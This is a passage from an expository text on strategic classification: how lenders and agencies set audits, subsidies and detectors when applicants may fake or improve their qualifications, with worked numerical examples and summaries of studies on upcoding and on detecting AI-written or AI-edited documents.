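The bank could spend part of its audit budget on making improvement cheaper, for example by developing material that teaches borrowers to manage their money. Suppose it has a budget B and spends b of it this way, which reduces everyone's improvement costs to a fraction s(b) of what they were. The rest pays for audits. If all applicants value acceptance equally, Estornell and colleagues show that the best split maximizes

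(B − b) / s(b).

Moving money from audits to subsidies lowers the ratio's numerator, because the bank audits less, and its denominator, because improvement gets cheaper. If a subsidy of b multiplies improvement costs by s(b) = 1/(b + 1), the best subsidy from a budget of B is (B − 1)/2. With a budget of 9, the bank should spend 4 on subsidies, which cuts improvement costs by 80% and raises the ratio from 9 to 25. If people with improvement costs of up to 0.18 would improve under audits alone, splitting the budget this way would raise that limit to 0.5.

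Subsidies are worthwhile if spending a given share of the budget on them cuts improvement costs by a larger share. Teaching material could meet this condition because the bank develops it once for everyone, while direct payments to each borrower seem less likely to meet it. When some applicants value acceptance more than others, the most profitable split of the budget may differ from the one that is best for improvement.

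Only the assumption that the classifier is fixed prevents a bank from responding to these subsidies by raising its standard for approval, as a bank did in Hu and colleagues' work. Estornell and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that bank regulators typically require lenders to apply a model consistently for a period. A bank could still raise the standard when it next revises the model.

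### Rules designed to encourage improvement

Some researchers try to encourage improvement through the classifier itself. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that improving costs more than faking but tends to raise a score further, and that neither has a certain result. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* shows how the choice then depends on an applicant's distance from the bar. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.2 and improving costs 0.3:

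| Applicant's position | Chance of acceptance by faking | By improving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the bar | 95% | 100% | Fake (0.75 against 0.70) |
| Further below | 50% | 100% | Improve (0.70 against 0.30) |
| Far below | 0% | 20% | Do nothing |

Raising the threshold can move people from the first row to the second, where faking is no longer enough to reach it. If improving takes much more effort, nobody does it, however close they are to the threshold, and raising it doesn't change that. If improving takes a moderate amount of effort, some people who are too far away to find it worthwhile risk faking instead.

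The model has no detector, so faking fails only when it adds too few points to reach the cutoff. This may be a reasonable description of people who pay to be added to a stranger's credit account, which raises a score by a limited amount, but it doesn't fit payslip forgers, because a higher cutoff can't stop them.

In simulations based on American credit scores, more unqualified borrowers improved when the lender anticipated their responses. When a lender ignored gaming and lowered its bar for Black borrowers to equalize acceptance rates, fewer of them improved, because faking was now enough to get accepted. A lender that anticipated gaming could equalize the rates with a smaller change to the bar. The scores were real, but the researchers set the costs and effects of faking and improving from published estimates.

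Raising the bar can increase faking. Xie and colleagues found that if the chance of catching a fake and the chance that improvement succeeds add up to less than 1, faking increases as the bar rises to some middle level, then decreases as it rises further.

The gaming-proof bar may be stricter than necessary if applicants who raise their scores have really improved. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that someone who raises their score becomes as likely to be qualified as a person who started with that score. With one feature, the most accurate bar then lies between the one that ignores applicants' responses and the one that treats them all as gaming. For the bank in the first section, those two bars were 50 and 60. If every point gained reflected real improvement, a borrower who climbed from 45 to 50 would repay, and a bar of 50 would make no mistakes.

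In less clear-cut populations, a bar set without considering how applicants will respond can still be too low, because people stop as soon as they reach it, at a score where they may have only an even chance of being qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* finds that the gaming-proof rule is a better approximation than the rule that leaves out applicants' responses. But the paper's central assumption excludes forged payslips.

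Improvement can also become the better choice for applicants over a longer period. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) and *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cite an earlier finding that an institution can encourage improvement only if some form of improvement gives a better return on effort than every form of gaming. Both then argue that a suitable series of classifiers can encourage improvement in the long run without any other incentive. One possible reason is that real improvements last, while applicants have to repeat their gaming. If faking income takes 0.3 units of effort at each review and earning it takes 0.8 units once, faking takes less effort over two reviews (0.6) but more over three (0.9).

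### When applicants use advice to fake

Applicants can also use advice about how to qualify to learn what to fake. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) studies applicants who don't know the classifier but can copy profiles that others share, for example on a lending forum. Advice is especially useful to copy because it describes a profile that only just qualifies.

Suppose a bank gains 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 1 on each default. It advises one borrower, who improves and repays, but three others see the advice, falsely claim to have improved, and default on their loans. The bank loses 2 overall, so it would have done better to give no advice. Chen and colleagues find that profit-seeking institutions often withhold advice for this reason. People who would have improved then face higher costs or turn to faking, and disadvantaged groups often suffer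 most.

In simulations on three real datasets, giving advice to more people generally led fewer to improve and more to fake. Each accepted or advised profile had a 70% chance of becoming public, and institutions had no way to check claims. The result is therefore a serious objection to advice without detection, but a weaker one to advice backed by audits. A bank can also favour advice that is easy to verify, such as paying off a card, which it can confirm with a credit bureau.

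Chen and colleagues propose that governments or other third parties subsidize improvement. Subsidies require no verification, so they don't expose truthful people to wrongful fines. In the simulations, nearly everyone improved as the cost of improving approached zero. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because they helped only people who could already improve fairly cheaply. The study does not establish whether the benefits would justify the expense.

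### When improvement is out of reach

Advice doesn't help people who can't follow it because improving costs too much, and in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, audits lead such people to give up. If improvement costs in the audit example ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, an audit rate of 50% would lead about 50 of the 100 borrowers to improve and the other 50 to drop out. The bank would see only honest applications and might wrongly conclude that audits had led all the fakers to improve.

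Halving everyone's costs would bring the other 50 within reach. Another approach is to set intermediate goals. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for choosing reachable targets that produce the most improvement. But a partial improvement won't get someone a loan unless the bank rewards it.

Defenders of deterrence can reply that a bank shouldn't lend to people who would default, even if they have no affordable way to qualify, but this doesn't justify rejecting qualified people who can't afford to exceed the standard. Every qualified borrower in Couto and colleagues' model can afford to adapt. In the settled mix, a real borrower who couldn't adapt would be refused by about 65% of lenders, and any advice from those lenders would be to improve finances that were already good enough.

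## Why detectors of falsified information stay imperfect

In one scenario modelled by Couto and colleagues, moderate lenders catch every fake, and in Estornell and colleagues' models, audits never make mistakes. Better software can make real detectors more accurate but not perfect, because some false files look exactly like true ones.

### How overlap limits any detector

Suppose a bank can tell four kinds of application apart, and each kind makes up the following shares of honest and fake files (all figures invented):

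| What the bank sees | Honest files | Fake files | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip agrees with bank statement | 70% | 30% | −40 |
| No bank statement | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Small discrepancy in the income | 8% | 25% | +17 |
| Account numbers contradict each other | 2% | 15% | +13 |

The total variation distance measures how different the two populations of files look. It is the sum of the positive differences, here 10 + 17 + 13 = 40 points, or 0.4. A distance of 0 means that each kind of file is equally common in both populations, and a distance of 1 means that no fake looks like any honest file. If H(x) is the share of honest files that are of type x and G(x) is the share of fake ones,

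TV = Σ max(G(x) − H(x), 0).

For any detector, the catch rate d minus the false-flag rate f cannot exceed this distance. Let r(x) be the chance, between 0 and 1, that the detector flags a file of type x. Then

d − f = Σ r(x)·[G(x) − H(x)]

≤ Σ max(G(x) − H(x), 0) = TV.

The second line follows because flagging a type with a negative difference lowers the sum, and flagging a type with a positive difference adds at most that difference. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to both software and human inspectors.

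The bank can reach the limit by flagging the last three types, which catches 70% of fakes but also flags 30% of honest applicants. If it flags only contradictory account numbers, it catches 15% of fakes and flags 2% of honest applicants. A bank willing to flag 5% of honest applicants could also flag a random three-eighths of the files with small discrepancies, which raises the catch rate to about 24%. The detector in the first section, which caught 80% of fakes and flagged 5% of honest files, would need a distance of at least 0.75, which this bank can't reach unless it gets more information about applicants.

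Closer analysis may help, since a specialist might be able to split "small discrepancy" into innocent and suspicious kinds. Such a split never reduces the distance and can increase it. But once the bank has used everything in the file, it can improve detection only with information from elsewhere.

*Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (2025) gives one example of overlap. A medical training applicant's personal statement, written before generative AI, still scored 20% AI-generated.

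### Fakers can choose what to submit

Fakers can change their column in the table because they choose which kind of file to send. If they learn which files look ordinary and shift their shares to 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Honest applicants can't easily increase the distance again, since they submit the documents they have.

Applicants who falsify information also need to exceed the threshold only slightly. If a bank requires an income of $55,000, the amount on a forged payslip for $56,000 does not distinguish it from genuine ones, whatever the borrower actually earns.

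*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) works out how far such imitation goes when a defender and an attacker each anticipate the other. In its model, the attacker gets a reward even if the defender detects the attack, but then also incurs a penalty. The model fits a benefit that an agency pays before checking the claim better than it fits a loan that a bank refuses at the outset.

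Suppose an agency receives 900 honest claims and 100 fake ones. Detection costs a faker 9 and is worth 9 to the agency, and each false alarm costs the agency 2. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the model gives:

| Size of claim | Honest claims | Reward for a fake | Fake claims | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 540 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 225 | 4 | 50 | 1/3 |
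| Large | 135 | 7 | 30 | 2/3 |

A faker expects to gain 1 from any of the three sizes of claim, since 4 − 9/3 and 7 − 9 × 2/3 also equal 1. The agency can't gain by changing its flags either. Medium and large claims both contain 4.5 honest claims for every fake, so catching one more fake gains the agency 9 but brings false alarms that lose it 9. The agency has to decide some flags at random, because fakers would stop making large claims if it always flagged them and would make only large claims if it never did.

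Among the claims that the agency sometimes flags, fakes are spread in the same proportions as honest claims (50 to 30, and 225 to 135). Dritsoula and colleagues prove this in general. If p is the share of all claims that are fake, c_fa the cost of a false alarm and c_d the cost of detection to the faker, then for any type that the agency flags sometimes but not always,

share of fakes of this type = [(1 − p)·c_fa / (p·c_d)] × share of honest claims of this type.

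If every faker had made a large claim, the distance between fake and honest claims would have been 0.85. Imitating honest claims reduces the distance to 0.4, but it means the fakers give up some of the biggest rewards.

### Missed fakes against false alarms

The agency in this example catches 37% of fakes and flags 18% of honest claims. If it decides that a false alarm is twice as bad, with a loss of 4, then in the new equilibrium it flags a third of large claims and no others, while 60 fakers make large claims and 40 make medium ones. The false-flag rate drops to 5% and the catch rate to 20%, and each faker expects to gain 4 instead of 1. With the information it has, the agency can protect honest claimants only by missing more fakes.

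The model takes the number of fakers as given, so it leaves out people the agency might deter from faking. It also assumes that the penalty for being caught is the same whatever the claim. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit tax fines, which usually grow with the amount misreported.

### Spreading a fake over several features

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show, in an extension of their main model, that an applicant can gain by splitting a fake across several features if small fakes are harder to catch than large ones. Suppose a detector has an 80% chance of catching a fake that supplies all the missing points on one feature, but only a 20% chance of catching a fake half that size. If the applicant instead fakes half of the points on each of two features, and the two checks are independent, the chance of getting caught falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

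They also show that this advantage has a limit. However someone spreads a fake over n features, at least one feature must supply at least 1/n of the missing points. If the detector catches fakes of that size nearly as well as full-sized ones, spreading stops being worthwhile. A detector that compared features with one another might also pick up that several were slightly too high, but the calculation doesn't cover this.

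### Why institutions don't know what fakes look like

To fill in the first table or train a detector, a bank needs to know which of its past files were fake, and it usually doesn't. It can't reliably tell from repayment, because some borrowers with genuine payslips default and some with forged ones repay. Most confirmed fakes are ones that an earlier check caught, so a detector trained on them may only get better at catching the same kind.

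*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in Medicare, the American public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over. The government pays contracted insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their patients. Some insurers add extraneous diagnoses to get paid more, an illegal practice called upcoding. Upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year, even though the government spent about $100 million on audits in 2023. Penalties are rare, and researchers have no records labelled as gamed or honest.

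Without labeled examples, fraud analysts commonly look for outliers, records that differ sharply from the rest. This fails if gaming is so common that gamed records look normal, or if each gamed record is only slightly wrong.

Chang and colleagues instead compare how different agents, such as insurers, treat similar cases. Suppose an insurer's patients truly have a disease at rate t and the insurer reports rate y. It gains y and incurs a cost of k(y − t)², where k is its reluctance to game. The best report is then y = t + 1/(2k). One of the paper's examples has two insurers:

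| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate among its own patients | 5% | 12% |
| Reluctance to game (k) | 10 | 30 |
| Rate it reports | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for A's patients | 10% | 6.7% |

B reports more disease, but A exaggerates three times as much. The government can't calculate k because it doesn't know the true rates of disease. The 10% that A reports could be entirely false, which would make k equal to 5, or almost entirely true, which would make k very large. But if the government could predict what B would have reported for A's patients, it would see that A reports more than B would for the same people, and so is more willing to game.

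The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts whether a given insurer would report the disease for a patient with given characteristics.
2. For each pair of insurers, predict what both would report for the same patients.
3. Rank the insurers from the highest reporter to the lowest.

Chang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true order of reluctance under strong assumptions. The insurers must face the same payment rule and the same underlying costs of gaming, apart from k. Extra diagnoses must bring in more money, but not at an increasing rate, while the cost of exaggerating must rise more and more steeply. The data must include everything that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and their diagnosis, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being with every insurer. Any remaining difference between insurers must come from gaming, and not from some insurers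 having doctors who are better at finding disease.

### How well the ranking works

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that met these assumptions, with 20 agents and 500 records each. When the agents' populations differed a lot, auditing the top seven agents in the best causal ranking found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for an outlier detector. At the highest level of difference, ranking agents by payout did worse than ranking them at random, because an agent with healthy patients can exaggerate a lot and still report little disease. When the populations were alike, the causal method did about as well as the outlier detector.

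They then applied it to 37,893 Medicare patients. Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so they used claims that providers submitted directly to Medicare and treated each state as one agent. The model used patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses to compare how often states reported uncomplicated diabetes in 2019.

Nobody knows how the states truly rank for gaming, so Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. However, the strongest positive correlation was only 0.29, and it was the only one of the top five with a p-value below 0.05. Even if none of the 104 statistics were related to gaming, about five would be expected to have p-values that low by chance. The simulation is therefore better evidence,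 but it shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

A high rank is also weak evidence that a particular agent falsified information, since someone ranks first even when everyone is honest. The ranking also doesn't show which of an agent's records are false. An institution can use it to help decide whom to audit, but not whom to punish. Chang and colleagues recommend running such a system alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results, partly because people with little power may be unable to defend themselves against a false accusation.

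The method also needs many records for each agent. A bank could use it to compare mortgage brokers who each submit hundreds of applications, but could learn little from it about a borrower who applies once.

### What recent tests have measured

Detectors of AI-written text have become very accurate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged 0.00% of fully human documents and 96.7% of fully AI-written ones. The total variation distance between the human and AI distributions of those documents must therefore be at least 0.967. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either Pangram or GPTZero, but it tested them on only 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200.

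Applicants' essays are a harder test because nobody can be sure who wrote them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that bans AI use. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so almost no essays from 2020 to 2022 could have been AI-written, and the researchers counted any flags from those years as false. GPTZero flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants from those years for having at least one essay it rated "written by AI" with high confidence, and Pangram flagged 0.3%.

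The false-flag rates for single essays were lower, at 0.3% or less each year. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the detectors had several chances to flag the same person wrongly. An institution that checks many documents per applicant should therefore ask for the false-flag rate per person.

The results also depend on what counts as AI writing. Both detectors have a "mixed" label for essays that are partly human and partly AI. Counting mixed essays as AI use raised Pangram's false-flag rate to between 6% and 12% of applicants, depending on the year. The programme also bans partial AI use, so it would have to choose between missing such use and accusing many more honest applicants.

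Isley and colleagues couldn't measure what share of AI-written essays the detectors caught, because they don't know which of the later essays were AI-written. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants and Pangram flagged 46%. False flags are too rare to explain most of that gap, so either Pangram missed more AI essays or the two detectors differ in what they count as AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a similar disagreement between GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram. Of 500 articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written.

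People were worse than software at detecting AI-written essays. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays for how likely they were to be AI-written. If an essay GPTZero labelled as AI-written were paired at random with one it labelled as human-written, the officers' ratings would rank the first as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An essay detector also can't verify the claims a lender relies on. For example, it can find signs that AI wrote an applicant's account of running a charity, but it can't determine whether the charity exists.

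Forged documents and images have proved harder to catch. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced loan reviewers 134 financial documents in which AI agents had replaced the real owner's identity with an invented one. The reviewers did not know that anything was false. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people and four general-purpose AI models on evidence photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes, including receipts. The set had 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated ones. The table puts these results next to those for text:

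| Detector and material | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1, fully AI-written documents | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| Pangram 3.1, applicants' essays (Isley and colleagues) | Unknown | 0.3% of applicants |
| GPTZero, applicants' essays (Isley and colleagues) | Unknown | 0.8% of applicants |
| Four AI models, images from one of the hardest generators (Tan and colleagues) | 5.9% | 0% |
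| Three loan reviewers, edited documents (Ren and colleagues) | 10.6% | Not measured |

The AI models in the image test never flagged a real photograph, but they achieved this largely by accepting nearly every image from the hardest generators as real. A false-flag rate of zero therefore means little without the catch rate. Human participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Newer AI models may do better, though image generators are improving too.

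Only 14 of the loan reviewers' 132 judgements included a concern that pointed to a real edit, and all 14 involved account or taxpayer numbers that didn't match. No comment about a document's appearance identified an edit, and three judgements of "suspicious" rested entirely on features of the genuine originals, such as a large transfer. The researchers' own checks found mismatched numbers in 101 of the 132 files, so software that compares numbers could probably have caught many more. The study included no genuine files, so it can't show how many honest applicants such software would flag. It also comes from Scam.ai, a company that works on detection, and three reviewers are too few to represent their profession.

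### Where an independent record exists

A bank can ask the employer or a tax authority what an applicant earned instead of judging whether the payslip looks genuine. Suppose payroll records agree with 99% of truthful income claims and 1% of false ones. A bank that flags every disagreement then catches 99% of fakes and flags 1% of honest applicants, so the distance between honest and fake applications is at least 0.98. A more convincing payslip doesn't help the faker, because the record comes from someone else. Ren and colleagues suggest evaluating checks with independent sources alongside human review.

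Such checks take time and money, which is one reason to use them only on applicants flagged by a cheaper detector. At $20 each, checks on all 10,000 applicants in the first section's example would cost $200,000, while checks on only the 875 people flagged would cost $17,500. If the records are accurate, these checks clear all 475 honest people who were flagged, after some delay, and confirm the 400 fakes. The 100 fakes that the detector missed still get through.

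The near-perfect accuracy applies to one claim at a time, and only if the record measures what the applicant is claiming. A tax return for last year can't confirm what someone earned last month, and a payroll record doesn't cover cash work. An agency could verify a carer's wages almost without error and still have no record of how many hours a week they spend looking after a sick parent.

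## When better or more frequent checks help honest applicants and when they hurt them

A lender that compares income claims with payroll records may catch nearly every fake, while one whose staff look over the documents may catch one in ten. Couto and colleagues study only moderate lenders that catch no fakes or all of them, and those two cases lead to opposite markets. The calculations for catch rates in between come from this reference's extension of their model, which keeps the same payoffs and the same rule for how strategies spread.

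### How many fakes a lender has to catch

Suppose moderate lenders catch each fake with probability d and never flag an honest application. A faker then gets a loan from a moderate lender with probability 1 − d, while someone who has improved always gets it. Harsh lenders still reject both. If m is the share of lenders that are moderate, an unqualified borrower who fakes instead of improving gains

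c_I − c_F − d·b·m = 4 − 50dm.

When every lender is moderate, unqualified borrowers do better by improving than by faking once d exceeds 4/50, or 8%, because faking saves 4 but getting caught loses a loan worth 50. This is the condition pΔ ≥ D from the section on audits. Above 8%, the good outcome is stable: all lenders are moderate, no qualified borrower adapts, and every unqualified borrower improves.

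Nobody fakes in the good outcome, so everyone does as well with a detector that catches 10% of fakes as with a perfect one. The detector also finds no fraud in that outcome, so a lender that judged it by the number of frauds it found might scrap it.

The harsh outcome is also stable at every catch rate below 100%. All unqualified borrowers fake in that outcome, so a lender that lowers its bar alone accepts every fake that its detector misses. If half of borrowers are qualified, that lender earns 5 per applicant on good loans and loses 25(1 − d) on bad ones, where d is the catch rate. At a catch rate of 80%, its net earnings are zero. A harsh lender earns the same 5 on good loans and loses nothing on bad ones.

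The market's outcome depends on where it starts. A market that meets both conditions in the table moves to the good outcome. The last column assumes that all qualified borrowers are adapting, which is the worst case for moderate lenders.

| Catch rate | Improving beats faking if moderate lenders exceed | A moderate bar earns more than a harsh one if fakers are below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% of lenders | 18% of unqualified borrowers |
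| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 13% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 8% | 100% |

A detector that catches 10% of fakes can therefore preserve a market that is already lenient and mostly honest, but it could hardly create one.

If each population starts evenly split, lenders start to relax immediately only if the catch rate d exceeds 60%. Below that, moderate lenders initially lose more on missed fakes than they gain from the good customers whom harsh lenders reject. The market can still recover, because faking may fall before too many lenders have tightened. In numerical solutions where lenders and borrowers adjust equally fast, it recovers if d is at least about 35%. At 35%, the share of moderate lenders drops from 50% to about 30% and then climbs to 100%, while at 34% it keeps dropping.

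Lenders that adjusted much faster than borrowers would need a catch rate close to 60%, because they would tighten before faking had time to fall. The 60% figure is for a loss of 50 on each bad loan. If the loss were 100, lenders would begin to relax only above 80%.

### Why 8% is an optimistic figure

The 8% threshold is low because improvement costs only a tenth of what a loan is worth. If improving cost 25 instead of 5, faking would save 24, and the threshold would be 48%.

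Some people cannot afford to improve, so they can only fake or do nothing. In this model, a faker who gets caught loses only the 1 spent on the fake. Faking at a moderate lender is therefore worth 50(1 − d) − 1 to them, where d is the catch rate. This stays positive until d reaches 98%. If no unqualified borrower could improve, lenders could keep a moderate bar only by catching enough fakes to stay profitable. With half of borrowers qualified, that takes a catch rate above 80%.

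A penalty greatly lowers the catch rate needed to deter people who cannot improve. If fakers who were caught also lost 150, a rate of about 25% would be enough. A moderately good detector therefore deters faking only if improvement is within applicants' reach or if there is a penalty, and a penalty increases the harm to honest applicants who are wrongly flagged.

### When the detector also flags honest people

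Now let moderate lenders wrongly flag a share f of honest applications and reject them. Assume that harsh lenders flag no honest applicant, and that adapting does not change a qualified borrower's chance of a flag. The equation for qualified borrowers stays as it was, and the other two become:

dm/dt = r·m(1 − m)·[ρ·p_G·(n − f) + (1 − p_G)·(ρ(1 − f)(1 − z) − λ(1 − d)·z)]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)·[c_I − c_F − (d − f)·b·m]

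Setting d and f to 0 gives back the baseline, and setting d to 1 and f to 0 gives the perfect detector.

False flags weaken the incentive to improve because they also fall on people who have really improved. With false flags, the good outcome is stable only if the detection rate d exceeds the false-flag rate f by more than 8 percentage points. A detector that catches 30% of fakes and flags 25% of honest files fails this test because the difference is only 5 points, even though it catches far more than 8% of fakes. The difference can never exceed the total variation distance between fake and honest files, so if that distance is below 0.08, no detector setting can make the good outcome stable.

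A detector can pass the test and still leave honest applicants worse off. As in the case for better detection, qualified borrowers do worse than in the harsh market once the false-flag rate exceeds 10%. The lie detector in the first section caught 73.7% of liars and flagged 24.5% of truthful people. It would easily pass the test with a difference of about 49 points, but a qualified borrower would expect only about 38, compared with 45 in the harsh market.

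Lenders earn 10(1 − f) per applicant in the good outcome and 5 in the harsh one, so they prefer the detector until it flags half of honest applicants. When it flags between 10% and 50% of them, lenders gain while qualified borrowers are worse off. The good outcome would also be stable, because a lender that switched to a harsh bar would reject every qualified borrower who hadn't adapted, and a borrower who adapted would lose 5 without reducing the risk of a flag.

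That last point follows from the assumption that adapting doesn't affect flags, which may be wrong. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of enforcement, note that people often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. Applicants might do this by paying for certified documents or moving money between accounts so that their files look ordinary. If spending 5 removed all suspicion, qualified borrowers would spend it whenever 50f exceeded 5, which again means whenever the false-flag rate exceeded 10%. They would never end up with less than 45, but they would again bear the burden that the detector was supposed to remove.

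The 10% limit falls if a wrongful flag harms the borrower beyond the loss of the loan. If that extra harm is s, the limit is 5/(50 + s), so an accusation of fraud that hurts as much as losing the loan lowers it to 5%. If adapting cost more than 5, qualified borrowers could accept more false flags in exchange for a lower bar.

### Choosing a setting for a real detector

The example of the bank with four kinds of file, from the section on why detectors stay imperfect, can show how these conditions conflict. Suppose all moderate lenders had that bank's detector, and fakers kept sending the same mix of files.

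| What moderate lenders flag | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Moderate lenders needed for improving to beat faking | Qualified borrower's payoff in the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory account numbers | 15% | 2% | 62% | 49 |
| Those and three-eighths of small discrepancies | 24% | 5% | 41% | 47.5 |
| Those and all small discrepancies | 40% | 10% | 27% | 45 |
| Those and files with no bank statement | 70% | 30% | 20% | 35 |

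The setting in the last row needs the fewest moderate lenders to make improvement worthwhile, but it is also the worst for qualified borrowers, leaving them 10 worse off than the harsh market did. Because the good outcome stays stable in every row, a regulator could conceivably start with a strict setting and loosen it once faking had fallen. If fakers learned to imitate ordinary files, the differences in every row would shrink.

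Checking payroll records avoids most of this conflict. With a catch rate of 99% and a false-flag rate of 1%, a qualified borrower's expected payoff is 49.5, and improving is a better choice than faking once just over 8% of lenders are moderate.

Even with these records, a market that has settled into the harsh outcome can stay there, because a lender that relaxed alone would earn 4.70 per applicant instead of 5. If there are any false flags, a lender earns less by relaxing alone even when the detector catches every fake. A lender might accept this small loss to win customers, but borrowers in the model meet lenders at random, so a lower bar attracts nobody. Real borrowers can choose where to apply, and qualified ones would prefer a lender that didn't ask them to overpay, though fakers would probably prefer it too.

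### How often to check

A lender can also change how many applications it checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study this choice with imperfect audits. At an audit rate of p, the lender catches a faker with probability p and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability αp, where α is between 0 and 1. Anyone flagged loses the same stakes Δ, whether faking or honest. A share q of applicants is qualified, and the rest can only fake or not apply.

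Nobody gains by faking once the audit rate reaches p_g = (u − c)/Δ, where u is the value of acceptance and c is the cost of faking. Qualified people stop applying once the audit rate exceeds p_q = u/(αΔ), because their expected loss from wrongful flags is then greater than the value of acceptance. Since α is below 1, p_g is always lower than p_q, so a rising audit rate removes the incentive to fake before it drives qualified people away.

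Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.2, and Δ is 4, so a flagged applicant loses the acceptance and a further 3. Half of the applicants are qualified, and the lender flags honest applicants at half the audit rate. Applicants stop faking once the audit rate reaches (1 − 0.2)/4 = 20%, and qualified applicants stop applying once it exceeds 1/(0.5 × 4) = 50%.

| Audit rate | Unqualified people who fake | Honest applicants flagged | Accuracy | Qualified applicant's expected payoff |
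|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All | 0% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | All | 5% | 0.525 | 0.8 |
| 19% | All | 9.5% | 0.548 | 0.62 |
| 20% | None | 10% | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 35% | None | 17.5% | 0.913 | 0.3 |
| 50% | None | 25% | 0.875 | 0 |
| Above 50% | None | Nobody applies | 0.50 | 0 |

Accuracy here is the share of people the lender treats correctly, so wrongly flagging a qualified applicant counts as an error. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy has a single peak, at p_g, if 1 − qαp_g > q. Beyond the peak, no fakers are left to deter, and further audits only increase the number of honest people flagged.

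Auditing slightly too little is much worse for the lender than auditing slightly too much. At a 19% audit rate, the lender harms honest applicants nearly as much as at 20% but gets almost none of the benefit. A lender unsure of the exact threshold should therefore aim above it, though each extra percentage point leaves a qualified applicant 0.02 worse off.

Audits too rare to deter faking can make decisions less accurate. If 80% of applicants are qualified, accuracy falls from 0.80 with no audits to 0.762 at an audit rate of 19%, because the lender wrongly flags more people than it catches faking. Accuracy then jumps to 0.92 at a rate of 20%. If 95% are qualified, no audit rate improves accuracy, which is 0.95 without audits and 0.905 at the rate that stops faking. In this example, audits improve accuracy only if fewer than about 91% of applicants are qualified.

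At the peak, where the audit rate is 20%, qualified applicants have an expected payoff of 0.6. That is worse for them than no audits if the lender would otherwise accept everyone, which would give them 1, but better if fraud would otherwise make the lender stop lending, which would leave them with nothing.

Making each audit more accurate helps honest applicants in either case. If α were 0.1 instead of 0.5, auditing 20% of applicants would still stop all faking but would flag only 2% of honest applicants. Qualified people would expect a payoff of 0.92, accuracy would be 0.99, and no audit rate would drive them away.

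### How false flags weaken deterrence

False flags don't change p_g in this example because unqualified applicants can't get accepted by applying honestly. An applicant who could improve would have to consider that an honest application might be penalized too.

Polinsky and Shavell explain the general effect, which economists have known since the 1980s. Suppose a person gains g by breaking a rule, the authority checks with probability p, and the fine is F. A check wrongly clears a guilty person with probability ε_A and wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability ε_C. Breaking the rule pays if

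g − p(1 − ε_A)F > −p·ε_C·F, or equivalently g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C)·p·F.

Missed violations and false flags both make breaking the rule more attractive. The term in brackets is a check's catch rate minus its false-flag rate. This difference also determines whether the good outcome is stable in the population model.

In the audit example, suppose an applicant could improve for 0.5 or fake for 0.2. If audits never flagged honest people, an audit rate of 7.5% would make improving as good a choice as faking. If honest applicants are flagged at half the audit rate, the audit rate has to be 15%. At that rate either choice is worth 0.2 to the applicant, compared with 0.5 for improving under error-free audits.

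A lender with an inaccurate check therefore has to use it more often, which produces more false flags. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that spending money to reduce errors may be worthwhile for society. They also point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. The qualified people in the table who stop applying are an example.

### When applicants differ

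The abrupt changes in the table come from treating everyone in each group as identical. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulate 200,000 people who differ from one another. Qualified applicants have alternatives, such as an offer from another lender, worth between 0 and 0.9, and the cost of faking ranges from 0.05 to 0.8. The stakes are 6, and the lender flags honest applicants at 22% of the audit rate.

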